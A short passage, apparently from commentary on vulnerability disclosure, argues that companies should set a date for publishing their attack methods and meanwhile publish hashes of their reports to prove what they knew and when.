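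The companies have not said when they will publish their methods. Even a date several years away would be useful, because slow organisations would have a deadline and cryptographers would know when they could check the work. In the meantime, the companies could publish a hash of each report. This would reveal nothing about the attacks and would later prove what each company knew when it posted the hash.
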